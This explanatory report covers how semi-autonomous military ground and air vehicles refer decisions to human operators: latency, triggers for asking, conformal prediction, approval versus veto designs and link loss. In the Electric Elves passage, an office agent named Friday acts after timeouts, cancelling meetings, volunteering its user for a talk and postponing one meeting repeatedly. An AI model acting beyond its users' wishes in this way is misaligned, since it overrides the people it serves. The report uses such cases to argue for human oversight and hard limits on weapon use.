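# Operator requests, signal delay and link loss in semi-autonomous military ground and air vehicles

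## How a vehicle and its operator divide decisions

Semi-autonomous military vehicles are aircraft and ground vehicles, usually uncrewed, that do part of their work alone and refer some decisions to a human operator. The operator may be in an armored vehicle a few kilometers away, in another aircraft, or at a base on another continent. Armed forces use or test these vehicles for reconnaissance, supply runs, casualty evacuation, escorting crewed aircraft, and attack.

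A semi-autonomous vehicle and its operator need a communications link to divide decisions between them. When the vehicle meets a situation that its software cannot resolve, it sends an operator request, a message asking for a decision, a permission or a piece of information. The operator may be busy when the message arrives, an enemy may be jamming the radio, and the situation may have changed by the time an answer gets back. How much these problems matter depends on what the vehicle is allowed to do by itself, both in steering and in picking targets for its weapon. People often confuse these two kinds of decision, but they are separate.

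### Who steers

In teleoperation, a human steers the vehicle continuously from a distance. Most unmanned vehicles in the war in Ukraine work this way. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the link as a tether that drones and ground robots need to move, find targets and fire. The typical aircraft is the first-person-view drone, a small machine that its pilot flies into a target while watching video from its camera. On the ground, crews steer robots that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. A strike with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

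Under supervisory control, the human sets goals and handles exceptions while the vehicle steers itself. In a test that Boeing announced in December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft, shot down a target drone in Australia. Airforce Technology reported that once the jet was airborne, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, took control of it to manage safety and the engagement. The clearest example for ground vehicles comes from civilian roads. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on remote help for self-driving cars, describes how cars such as Waymo's may halt at a construction zone or behind a stalled vehicle, send the scene to a remote operator and wait. The operator replies with an intention, such as "proceed" or "yield", or marks a point to drive to, and the car works out the steering and braking.

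A fully autonomous vehicle completes its task without asking a person to decide anything. The best-known ground example is Stanley, an unarmed Volkswagen that a Stanford University team fitted with sensors and computers. In October 2005 it drove a 132-mile desert course in Nevada with no human steering it and won the Pentagon's Grand Challenge race. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an aerial example, an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, people chose the area and AI identified the targets inside it.

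The CSIS analysts would not call that full autonomy. They maintain that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous system and that Russia's V2U attack drone comes closest. They set a high standard, under which a machine given a goal must plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target and choose how to strike it. A drone launched by its crew at a field they chose can fall well short of this standard and still kill someone whom no human selected.

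A vehicle can also switch modes during a flight. Pilots of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes, flew it by remote control most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### Who picks the target

For weapons, the most widely used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They depend on who selects the target, meaning who identifies a particular target or group of targets for attack.

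- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select targets and engage them with no further intervention by an operator.
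- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A supervised weapon is still autonomous because it can fire without the operator having chosen anything, though the operator can stop it. Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, or "on the loop", which is closest to the supervised category.

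The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group" and excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive's wording does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation a human selected.

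The word "intended" matters too, because it means the same hardware can be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that once an Altius has found a possible target, an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that what could be an autonomous weapon is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. If so, a change in operating procedure could make the drone an autonomous weapon without new hardware.

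These definitions date from January 2023. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No revised text seems to have appeared publicly.

None of the definitions concerns driving or flying. The U.S. Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are. An armed vehicle can therefore plan its route, avoid obstacles and keep formation by itself while an operator selects its weapon's targets. The Ghost Bat test seems to have paired an autonomous aircraft with a weapon that was semi-autonomous under the directive. Boeing called the shot an autonomous weapon engagement, but the Wedgetail operator held engagement authority throughout, according to Air Data News' *Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot*, and the crew of an F/A-18F fighter identified the target.

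### From question to answer

In this report, "escalation" means passing a decision from the machine to a human, or from an operator to a higher commander. Engineers sometimes use the word this way, but in writing on strategy it usually means the widening of a conflict.

An unmanned truck carrying ammunition along a forest track may detect a fallen tree and find no way around it that meets its safety limits. The truck stops and sends its operator a picture and a question, perhaps through a relay drone or a satellite. The operator is guiding a second truck through a village and doesn't see the message for a few seconds. After getting the second truck clear of the village, the operator studies the picture, decides that the first truck can squeeze past on the left, and sends the instruction. In the system that Xie and colleagues built, the vehicle's software then checks the instruction and rejects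 it if it is out of date or physically impossible.

Request latency is the time from the moment the truck sends its request to the moment it can act on the answer. It has five parts:

request latency = outbound delay + noticing time + queueing time + deciding time + return delay

The link causes the outbound and return delays, which together make up the round-trip delay. Noticing time runs from when the message arrives until the operator becomes aware of it. Queueing time is the wait while the operator finishes other work. Deciding time covers looking at the scene, understanding the question and choosing an answer. If the operator has to refer the matter to a commander, the total also includes the commander's noticing, queueing and deciding times, and any delay between the two.

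Xie and colleagues use a simpler split, into network latency and human latency. Network latency is the time the question and answer spend in transmission. Human latency is the time the operator needs to take in the scene, interpret the question and respond. This split is enough for one car with one attentive operator, but it has no separate term for delay while the operator is occupied with another vehicle. That is a serious omission for military use, where much of the appeal of supervisory control is that one person might look after several vehicles.

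Suppose, for example, that the link takes half a second each way, and the operator needs 4 seconds to notice the message, 20 to finish with the second truck and 10 to decide. The request latency is 35 seconds, and the link accounts for one of them. A faster radio could save at most that one second, while another operator with nothing else to do could save 20. If the link were badly jammed, it might cause most of the delay.

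The sum excludes the time the truck takes to detect the tree, because timing starts when the request goes out. Detection still leaves less time for an answer to help.

### How long a decision can wait

Vehicles refer four main kinds of decision to people:

- Route: whether to go on, which way to go, whether a gap is wide enough.
- Identification: what an object in the sensor picture is. The software may flag a shape as a possible target and leave it to the operator to say whether it is an enemy vehicle, a friendly one or a farmer's tractor.
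- Permission to fire, as with the Altius. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended has to break off or obtain more input from the operator.
- Fault recovery: what to do after a sensor fails, a wheel sticks or the vehicle loses track of its position. The operator may restart a system, send the vehicle home or give it up.

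The truck in the forest can wait for its answer. If the operator takes five minutes, the tree will still be there and the advice to pass on the left will still be good. The delay makes the ammunition late and leaves the truck in view of any enemy who is watching, which in some places would be reason enough to hurry. If the same truck had a gun for shooting down drones, and an attack drone appeared 300 meters away, closing at 30 meters a second, the drone would hit in 10 seconds. With the same latency of 35 seconds, permission to fire would arrive 25 seconds after the impact. The U.S. Department of Defense allows for such cases by letting operator-supervised autonomous weapons select and engage materiel (equipment) to defend deployed unmanned vehicles, without the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need.

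The deadline for a decision depends on more than the kind of decision. A question about the route can be as urgent as a question about firing if other things are moving. Xie and colleagues list ordinary traffic questions to which the right answer changes during the delay. For example, the answer to "Is the current left-turn gap sufficient to cross?" changes from "go" when the question is asked to "wait" a little later. An operator who judges the picture on the screen correctly can therefore still send the car into a collision.

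They put this in mathematical form. Let *a* be the action that the operator chooses and *τ* the latency. The safety of the choice, *S*(*a*, *τ*), is the probability that the space the car will occupy when it carries out the action, *τ* seconds after the scene the operator saw, does not overlap the space that other road users will occupy at that same moment. The action counts as safe if

*S*(*a*, *τ*) > 1 − *λ*

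where *λ* is the risk that the system's designers will accept. With *λ* at 0.01, the chance of avoiding a collision has to be above 99 percent, and it has to be that high at the time of execution. The latency is part of the definition, so an action that is safe at a delay of one second may be unsafe at four.

People are poor at making this calculation in their heads, so Xie and colleagues had the computer do it and mark where a collision becomes likely on the operator's view of the road. The markings change as the delay grows. In a driving simulator, this overlay cut the collision rate by a factor of up to 8.98 compared with a system that did not account for latency. The human delay was also simulated, and the calculation includes only the closest moving obstacle, so the gain with real operators in a crowded scene could be much smaller.

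Permission to fire can go out of date in the same way. An operator may see a picture of a military truck alone on a road and approve an attack, but a bus may have pulled up beside the truck by the time the approval reaches the weapon.

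## How a vehicle decides when to ask

A vehicle that refers decisions to an operator needs a rule for when to ask. Each request takes some of the operator's attention, and the situation may get worse while the vehicle waits, but a vehicle that never asks will make mistakes an operator would have caught. Engineers have based these rules on five triggers: a fixed list of decisions, the software's uncertainty, the harm an error could do, the vehicle's inability to do a task, and the expected benefit of an answer.

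### What triggers a request

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as one requiring a weapon to always ask before firing. The type of decision determines whether the vehicle asks, so it doesn't have to calculate anything. Anduril reportedly follows such a rule with the Altius, where an operator makes the final decision to engage. Fixed rules can also depend on the vehicle's condition. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline for a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. The robot sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimeters in more than 12 seconds, or if it had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. Operators can predict when such a rule will trigger a request, and a commander can check afterward whether the vehicle followed it. But the rule doesn't account for whether a person could help. In the robot study,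 only 47 percent of the fixed rule's alerts led to the operator stepping in and the robot then making progress.

An uncertainty threshold uses the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that a shape in the sensor picture is a military truck. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyzes a rule with two limits: the software answers "no" below the lower limit and "yes" at or above the upper limit, and a person decides in between. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the software would answer "yes" for a shape it scores at 0.95 and refer one it scores at 0.6 to a person. If all errors count equally, a human check prevents an expected min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors, because the software would otherwise pick the likelier answer and be wrong with the smaller probability. A check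 prevents the most errors when *p* is 0.5, so an operator with time for only a few checks should get the cases closest to 0.5.

Muric and Minton generously assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 95 percent of shapes scored at 0.95 really are trucks, and that the human reviewer never makes a mistake. They used only simulated scores in their tests.

Some targeting errors are worse than others, which is a reason to use expected harm to decide when to ask the operator. Suppose that attacking a civilian truck is 99 times as bad as letting a military one go. If the software puts the probability that a truck is military at 0.99, attacking has an expected harm of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, and holding fire has an expected harm of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. At any other probability, one of the two choices has an expected harm below 0.99, so the operator's answer is worth most at 0.99. The rule with limits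 of 0.1 and 0.9 would not ask the operator in that case.

A vehicle may also lack the capability to decide. The ammunition truck that met a fallen tree found no way around it within its safety limits, so it would have had no permitted option even if it had identified the obstacle with high confidence.

Expected benefit is the most general trigger for a request. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on when software should consult experts, gives the rule that a system gains from asking if the expected reduction in loss is greater than the consultation fee. For a vehicle, that reduction would have to outweigh the drawbacks of asking, including the use of the operator's time and the danger of waiting.

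Jiang and colleagues trained software to apply such a rule. From 134 simulated missions, the software learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. Twenty people then each supervised the real robot for three 10-minute sessions, while also checking whether it had labeled objects correctly. With the learned rule, the robot sent 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under the fixed rule. The share of alerts that led to progress rose from 47 to 63 percent. The robot also explored 678 square meters instead of 596, and participants reported a lower workload.

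The method has no formal guarantee, and most of the participants were novices. During training, the software earned a small reward for sending an alert even if nobody answered and the robot stayed stuck. The training therefore did little to discourage requests that the operator would miss, which could matter when the operator is busy.

### How long to wait for an answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) present a model for deciding when to ask a person and when to stop waiting for an answer. They developed it after problems with Electric Elves, an office assistant that about ten people at the University of Southern California used in the second half of 2000. Each user had a software agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker.

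In an early version, Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then had Friday decide for itself if the user had not answered within five minutes. When the time ran out, Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and Tambe's volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Tambe's also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. One user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

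A five-minute limit works well enough if the machine's decision is about as good as the user's. If the machine's decision is much worse, the limit just forces a bad decision after five minutes. Scerri and colleagues concluded that the right limit depends on four things:

- Decision quality: the expected value of a decision made at time *t*, counting both the chance of an error and what the error would cost. Let *h*(*t*) be the quality of the human's decision and *m*(*t*) the quality of the machine's.
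- Response-time distribution, *P*(*t*): how likely the human's answer is to arrive at each moment.
- Wait cost, *W*(*t*): the total cost of having gone without a decision until time *t*.
- An action that buys time. It has a price, and in return it sets the clock for the wait cost back by some amount. Friday could postpone a meeting; a vehicle could slow down, circle or pull behind cover.

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of such steps, written as a string of letters. *A* means the agent decides at once, and *H* means it asks the human and waits indefinitely. In *H*(5)*A*, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer, and decides alone if none comes. In *HDA*, the agent asks, takes a delaying action (*D*) to gain time, and finally decides alone.

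The expected utility of asking with a deadline *T* is

*EU*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*h*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *N*(*T*) [*m*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

where *N*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has arrived by time *T*. The integral covers every case in which the human answers in time: the value of the answer, less the cost of waiting for it, weighted by how likely it is to come at that moment. The last term covers the remaining cases, in which the machine decides at the deadline after paying the full wait cost.

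For example, a scout vehicle in view of the enemy has to choose between two roads. The operator's choice is worth 100 points and the vehicle's own choice 60. Answers arrive at random at a rate of 0.05 per second, or after 20 seconds on average. Each second of waiting is more dangerous than the last, so waiting *t* seconds subtracts a total of 0.05*t*² points, which is 5 points after 10 seconds and 20 points after 20 seconds.

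At any moment, one more second of waiting brings a 0.05 chance of gaining 40 points, which is worth 2 points. The same second costs 0.1*t* points, the rate at which the total is growing. The two are equal at 20 seconds. Before then, the vehicle should keep waiting, and after that it should take the decision back. With these numbers, the equation for expected utility simplifies to 60 + 2*T*e^(−*T*/20), which gives the following values:

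| Time limit | Requests answered in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds (never ask) | 0% | 60.0 |
| 5 seconds | 22% | 67.8 |
| 10 seconds | 39% | 72.1 |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 74.7 |
| 40 seconds | 86% | 70.8 |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 66.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 60.0 |

A vehicle that asks its operator and waits up to the best time limit scores 14.7 points more than one that decides at once. A vehicle that waits as long as it takes always gets an answer, but scores no higher than one that never asks.

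The vehicle should wait less time for a slower operator. If the operator took twice as long to answer, 40 seconds on average, one more second of waiting would be worth only 1 point, and the vehicle should stop waiting after 10 seconds. The operator would answer 22 percent of requests in time, and the expected value would fall to 64.6.

The 20-second limit exists only because the wait cost accelerates. If the wait cost rose by 1 point every second, the expected benefit of waiting another second would always exceed the added wait cost, so the vehicle should wait indefinitely, for an expected value of 80. If it rose by 3 points every second, the vehicle should never ask. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the wait cost does not accelerate and the chance of a response stays the same, an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back.

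The same example shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the scout can pull behind a wall after 20 seconds, which restarts the clock on the penalty for waiting. Leaving out the 20 points already lost, waiting another 20 seconds for the operator is then worth 74.7 points, against 60 for deciding immediately, so the move is worthwhile if it loses the scout fewer than 14.7 points. But the calculation gives the same result every 20 seconds, so a vehicle that loses few points by delaying could keep delaying, much as Friday did with the meeting. Scerri and colleagues dealt with this by raising the penalty for repeated delays and making it infinite for a fourth.

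The researchers built the model into Friday using a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they valued deciding at once at 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely at −277, and asking with a time limit at 41.9. In daily use, Friday did not repeat the earlier disasters, and its remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary. The researchers also generated random groups of decision-makers with different skills and response times, and in 70 percent of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once.

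The worked example's constant response rate allows an answer to arrive in the first instant, which is impossible over a link with any delay. The example also gives the human's decision its full value of 100 however late it arrives, but Xie and colleagues showed that correct advice about a gap in traffic can become dangerous within seconds. The general equation can handle both problems, since *P*(*t*) can start at zero and *h*(*t*) can fall, but someone has to estimate both curves for each kind of decision. The response times would also have to reflect how many other vehicles the operator is supervising.

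### Why decisions on force need a hard constraint

When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, Friday asked for help most often at intermediate penalties. It decided alone when the penalty was low, because its errors did little harm, and also when the penalty was high, because waiting for an answer was too risky even though its own decisions were poor. A weapon that used the same calculation would be least likely to consult anyone in the most urgent situations.

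A broken link has a similar effect. If an enemy cuts the scout's link, the response rate falls to zero and the expected value of waiting becomes 60 − 0.05*T*². The best time limit is then zero, so under the model the machine should act immediately. A scout that has not noticed the break will still wait its usual 20 seconds and end up with 40 points. Acting alone may be reasonable when the question is which road to take. But if the question is whether to fire, an enemy could make the vehicle decide without asking its operator, simply by jamming the link.

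The vehicle could also decide on its own to hold fire. In a pure utility calculation, that depends on the scores its designers assign. They might assign 100 points for hitting a military truck, −10,000 for hitting a civilian one and 0 for holding fire. If the software calculates a 99.5 percent probability that the target is a military truck, firing has an expected value of 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = 49.5 points, and the vehicle fires. If the software is overconfident and the true probability is 95 percent, the real expected value of that shot is −405 points.

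Decisions on force therefore need a hard constraint that removes the option of firing without approval before the software compares utilities. The safety constraints that Scerri and colleagues added to Friday can do this. Users could forbid an action in certain states, forbid a state altogether, or require Friday to eventually reach a state or take an action. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others forbade it to decide alone in certain situations. The plan must give a forbidden action a probability of exactly zero, however high its utility.

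If a user's constraints rule out every action in some state, the software has to avoid that state and any step that might lead to it. An armed vehicle would need at least one permitted action in every situation, such as holding fire or withdrawing. It could then follow the rule "never fire without an operator's approval" even if the operator never responded.

With only a few constraints, most of the planning still depends on the utility sum. Scerri and colleagues applied ten constraints, combined from all their users, to Friday's meeting planner. The constraints eliminated 1,180 of its 2,760 states, but Friday still had an average of about 2.5 actions to choose from in each remaining state, down from 3.3.

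### Requests with a statistical guarantee

A constraint on firing does not cover the machine's other decisions, and an overconfident machine will still fail to ask the operator about those. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for unreliable confidence scores. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan their next step with a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots.

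In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The language model lists possible next steps and scores each one, and the researchers add an option for "not listed here". To find out how far they can trust the scores, they first collect *N* example situations in which they know the right step. For each example, they subtract the model's score for the right step from 1, so a high number means that the right step got a low score. They sort these numbers from low to high and let *q* be the one at rank (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *ε* is the failure rate they are willing to accept. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if there are several, it asks a person to choose.

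With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15 percent, *q* is the 341st number in the list. If *q* is 0.8, every option with a score of 0.2 or higher stays in the set.

The method guarantees that the set contains the right step with probability at least 1 − *ε*. This holds even if the language model is bad at judging its own answers, because bad scores raise *q* and the robot then asks more often. The guarantee extends to finishing the task only if the person answers correctly, the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry out the step, and new situations come from the same distribution as the examples.

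Meeting the guarantee can require frequent requests to the operator. When a robot arm sorted toy food on a table with a target success rate of 75 percent, it succeeded in 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent without help. But it asked for help at 58 percent of steps and in 92 percent of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent, a mobile robot asked in 67 percent of trials. It had a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not its physical execution. In a test with a different language model, GPT-3.5, and no physical robot, the request rate rose to 86 percent.

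These targets are far too low for many military decisions, and higher targets need more data. A 99.9 percent target requires at least 999 examples. With fewer, the rank given by the formula is higher than the number of examples, so the set must include every option and the robot must ask every time.

A robot can also interpret an instruction with high confidence but be unable to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended conformal prediction to this case. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has an AI model compare descriptions of the outcomes with the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If one movement remains in the set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the operator a question in words, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the operator to steer the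 arm.

The guarantee has the same form as before, and Yuan and colleagues set the target at 85 percent. On the real arm, people had to intervene in 5 to 6 percent of the steps. The rate was 16 percent in one task and 26 percent in the other with a method that called for help when several copies of the control software disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted a question in words as a single step, however long the answer took, so the figures understate how often the robot would interrupt an operator who has other work.

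Another way to divide decisions is learning to defer, in which software trains on cases with known answers and learns which to decide itself and which to pass to a human. The usual aim is a low average error on cases like those in the training data. Achieving this guarantees less than a limit on the failure rate would, because the average can be low even when the error rate on a rare type of case is high. For systems that learn while in use, researchers often measure regret instead, which is how much worse the system did than the best fixed rule in hindsight.

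Much of this work treats the human as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that a person decides equally well all day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts who have limited capacity and whose feedback arrives late, so the penalty for passing on one more case depends on the current state of the system.

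The mix of cases a vehicle sends can also affect how well its operator judges them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify items that software had passed on to them. People who received a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common class than people who received a balanced mix. A vehicle that sends its operator pictures of almost only one kind could therefore make the operator worse at judging that kind.

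### When the battlefield differs from the examples

Jiang and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues tested their methods only on civilian robots. None of their experiments included a weapon, a jammed radio or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. These conditions are also a problem in principle for conformal prediction, because its guarantee depends on new situations resembling the calibration examples.

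*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper on a different use of the method, proves how much of the guarantee can be lost when conditions change. Let *ρ* be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the most that any event's probability differs between them. The guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − *ε* to 1 − *ε* − *ρ*. Suppose a vehicle has an 85 percent guarantee from training grounds, and half of the scenes it meets in combat are of a kind that never occurred in training. Then *ρ* is 0.5, and the guarantee drops to 35 percent. The vehicle may do better in practice. Nobody can measure *ρ* for a battlefield that the vehicle has yet to see, especially when the enemy is changing its camouflage and decoys.

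*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which concerns a two-armed robot, lists more ordinary causes of the same problem: changing surroundings, different operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors. Its guarantee also differs, because the researchers calibrated their alarm only on successful runs. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not the number of real failures the alarm will miss.

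*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) measures how well a robot detects that it needs help when conditions change. The researchers used a civilian robot arm in a toy kitchen and set conformal thresholds meant to miss no more than 20 percent of the moments when the robot needed help. Then they moved the objects and added some that the robot had never seen. A threshold calibrated only on the final success or failure of each attempt caught 76 percent of these moments under familiar conditions and 10 percent after the change. A threshold calibrated on step-by-step labels still caught about 75 percent after the change, but more than half of its alarms were false. The researchers' own method, a small neural network that tracks how uncertainty develops within each step, fell from 78 to 43 percent.

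The robot arm in this experiment stayed in the same toy kitchen and did the same four tasks throughout. An armed vehicle that moves from a training range to a town under shelling would face a much larger change.

Engineers can widen the safety margin to compensate. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) reports that this recovered some of the lost reliability on standard image datasets but made the prediction sets larger. A robot that asks whenever its set contains more than one option would then send more requests in unfamiliar conditions, when its operator may have the least time to answer.

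## Approval, veto and the action taken when nobody answers

Some of a vehicle's requests will get no answer in time, however well they are selected, so designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle does then. The main choice is between approval and veto. In an approval design, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, the vehicle acts only after the operator says yes. In a veto design, which they call management by exception, it acts unless the operator says no within a set time.

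The Patriot, a U.S. Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist.

### What silence means

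A machine may receive no answer because the operator agrees with it, has not seen the message or is still thinking. An enemy may also be jamming the radio, or the operator's "no" may arrive a second late. An approval design treats silence in all these cases as refusal, so its typical error is failing to take a correct action. A veto design treats it as consent, and its typical error is taking a wrong action that nobody stopped.

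Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 950 of them right and 50 wrong. The operator takes 20 seconds on average to answer, as in the earlier scout vehicle example, and always answers correctly.

| Time limit | Requests with no answer | Approval: right actions not taken | Veto: wrong actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 78% | 740 | 39 |
| 20 seconds | 37% | 349 | 18 |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 47 | 2 |

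Which design is better depends on how often the machine is wrong and how bad each error is. A longer limit does not affect this, because it reduces both errors in the same proportion. With 19 right proposals for every wrong one, the veto design does less harm only if taking a wrong action is less than 19 times as bad as missing a right one. The 99-to-1 weighting used earlier for attacks on civilian trucks is above that threshold, so the approval design does less harm here.

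The table leaves out the delay each design causes. In a simple veto design, every correct action waits until the time limit runs out, so a 60-second limit delays each one by a minute. An approval design can act as soon as the "yes" arrives. But permission to fire may be out of date if it arrives late, so it needs its own expiry time.

Link delay and the time an operator takes to notice a message both reduce the time left to decide whether to veto an action. If the link takes half a second each way and the operator needs four seconds to notice the message, a five-second veto window leaves no time to decide. An operator already watching the right screen will notice the message sooner and have more time to decide.

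Veto designs suit actions that are easy to undo. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes civilian drones that search rivers for drowning people. A drone with a high level of autonomy starts tracking a possible victim at once and requests human confirmation afterward, while one with a low level needs confirmation before it starts. If the more autonomous drone is wrong, it wastes some battery power and search time. The rescuers can also change a drone's permissions during the mission, for instance when the weather is unlike anything in its vision software's training data.

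### How operators use an approval or a veto

Operators also make mistakes when they do answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. A veto design makes this easier, because the operator can accept a suggestion by doing nothing.

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared manual control, approval and veto. Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The computer's advice was always correct for one group and 95 percent correct for the other, and participants didn't know in advance how reliable it would be. They performed clearly better with approval than with either veto or manual control. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust were less consistent and depended on the other conditions.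 With only twelve participants, the experiment provides little evidence about rare errors.

The veto did better in later simulations, in which each operator managed four highly autonomous aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The simulations varied the level of computer support, with four levels in all, and the pace of replanning, which was slow or fast. The veto design performed best on several measures, but operators who used it also showed signs of automation bias. Both results are possible because a veto saves the operator time on every correct proposal and causes harm on the few wrong ones, so an average score can hide the harm.

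An operator with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Early on there is little evidence that the machine is wrong, but an operator who waits for more may run out of time. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception. They studied it with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, under proposed rules that would let pilots choose more of their own flight paths while controllers handled the exceptions.

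### How a request should interrupt

An operator can't answer a request without noticing it, and noticing it interrupts other work. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, gives the example of someone who is guiding a drone while eight software agents look for news that could affect the mission. The agents could interrupt in four ways:

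- Immediate: the operator has to stop guiding the drone and deal with the message at once.
- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has a message, and the operator chooses when to open it, or whether to.
- Mediated: another program decides when to let the message through.
- Scheduled: messages arrive only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane tested the four methods on 36 people with a video game. Players moved stretcher-bearers to bounce diplomats jumping from an embassy into a truck, with three bounces for each diplomat. In each four-and-a-half-minute session, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 matching puzzles interrupted the game. The puzzles covered the screen while the diplomats kept falling.

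In the negotiated version, a puzzle flashed for 0.15 seconds and the player decided when to solve it. In the mediated version, the computer generally held the puzzles back until few diplomats were in the air. The scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

Players saved the most diplomats when they could negotiate interruptions, and the fewest when interruptions followed a fixed schedule. They answered the puzzles fastest when interrupted immediately, but also gave the most wrong answers. They did not save significantly more diplomats with mediated interruptions than with immediate ones, so the number of diplomats in the air was a poor guide to when a player could spare attention. No method suited everyone. Of the 36 players, 17 liked negotiation best and nine ranked it third or last. Players' ratings of their own ability to handle interruptions did not predict how well they did.

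McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general method, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in timing are critical. A message from a truck waiting in front of a fallen tree could flash and then wait for the operator, while a question about an approaching attack drone should take over the screen.

An interruption can lead an operator to leave a task unfinished. McFarlane gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a wind warning. They never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

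Negotiated interruption, which lets the operator postpone a request, is a bad match for a veto design. Players who could postpone the puzzles left more of them unsolved than players whom the computer interrupted at once. A postponed request stays unapproved in an approval design, but in a veto design the countdown continues and the machine acts if no veto arrives in time. A veto request should therefore interrupt the operator immediately, or its countdown should start only when the operator opens it.

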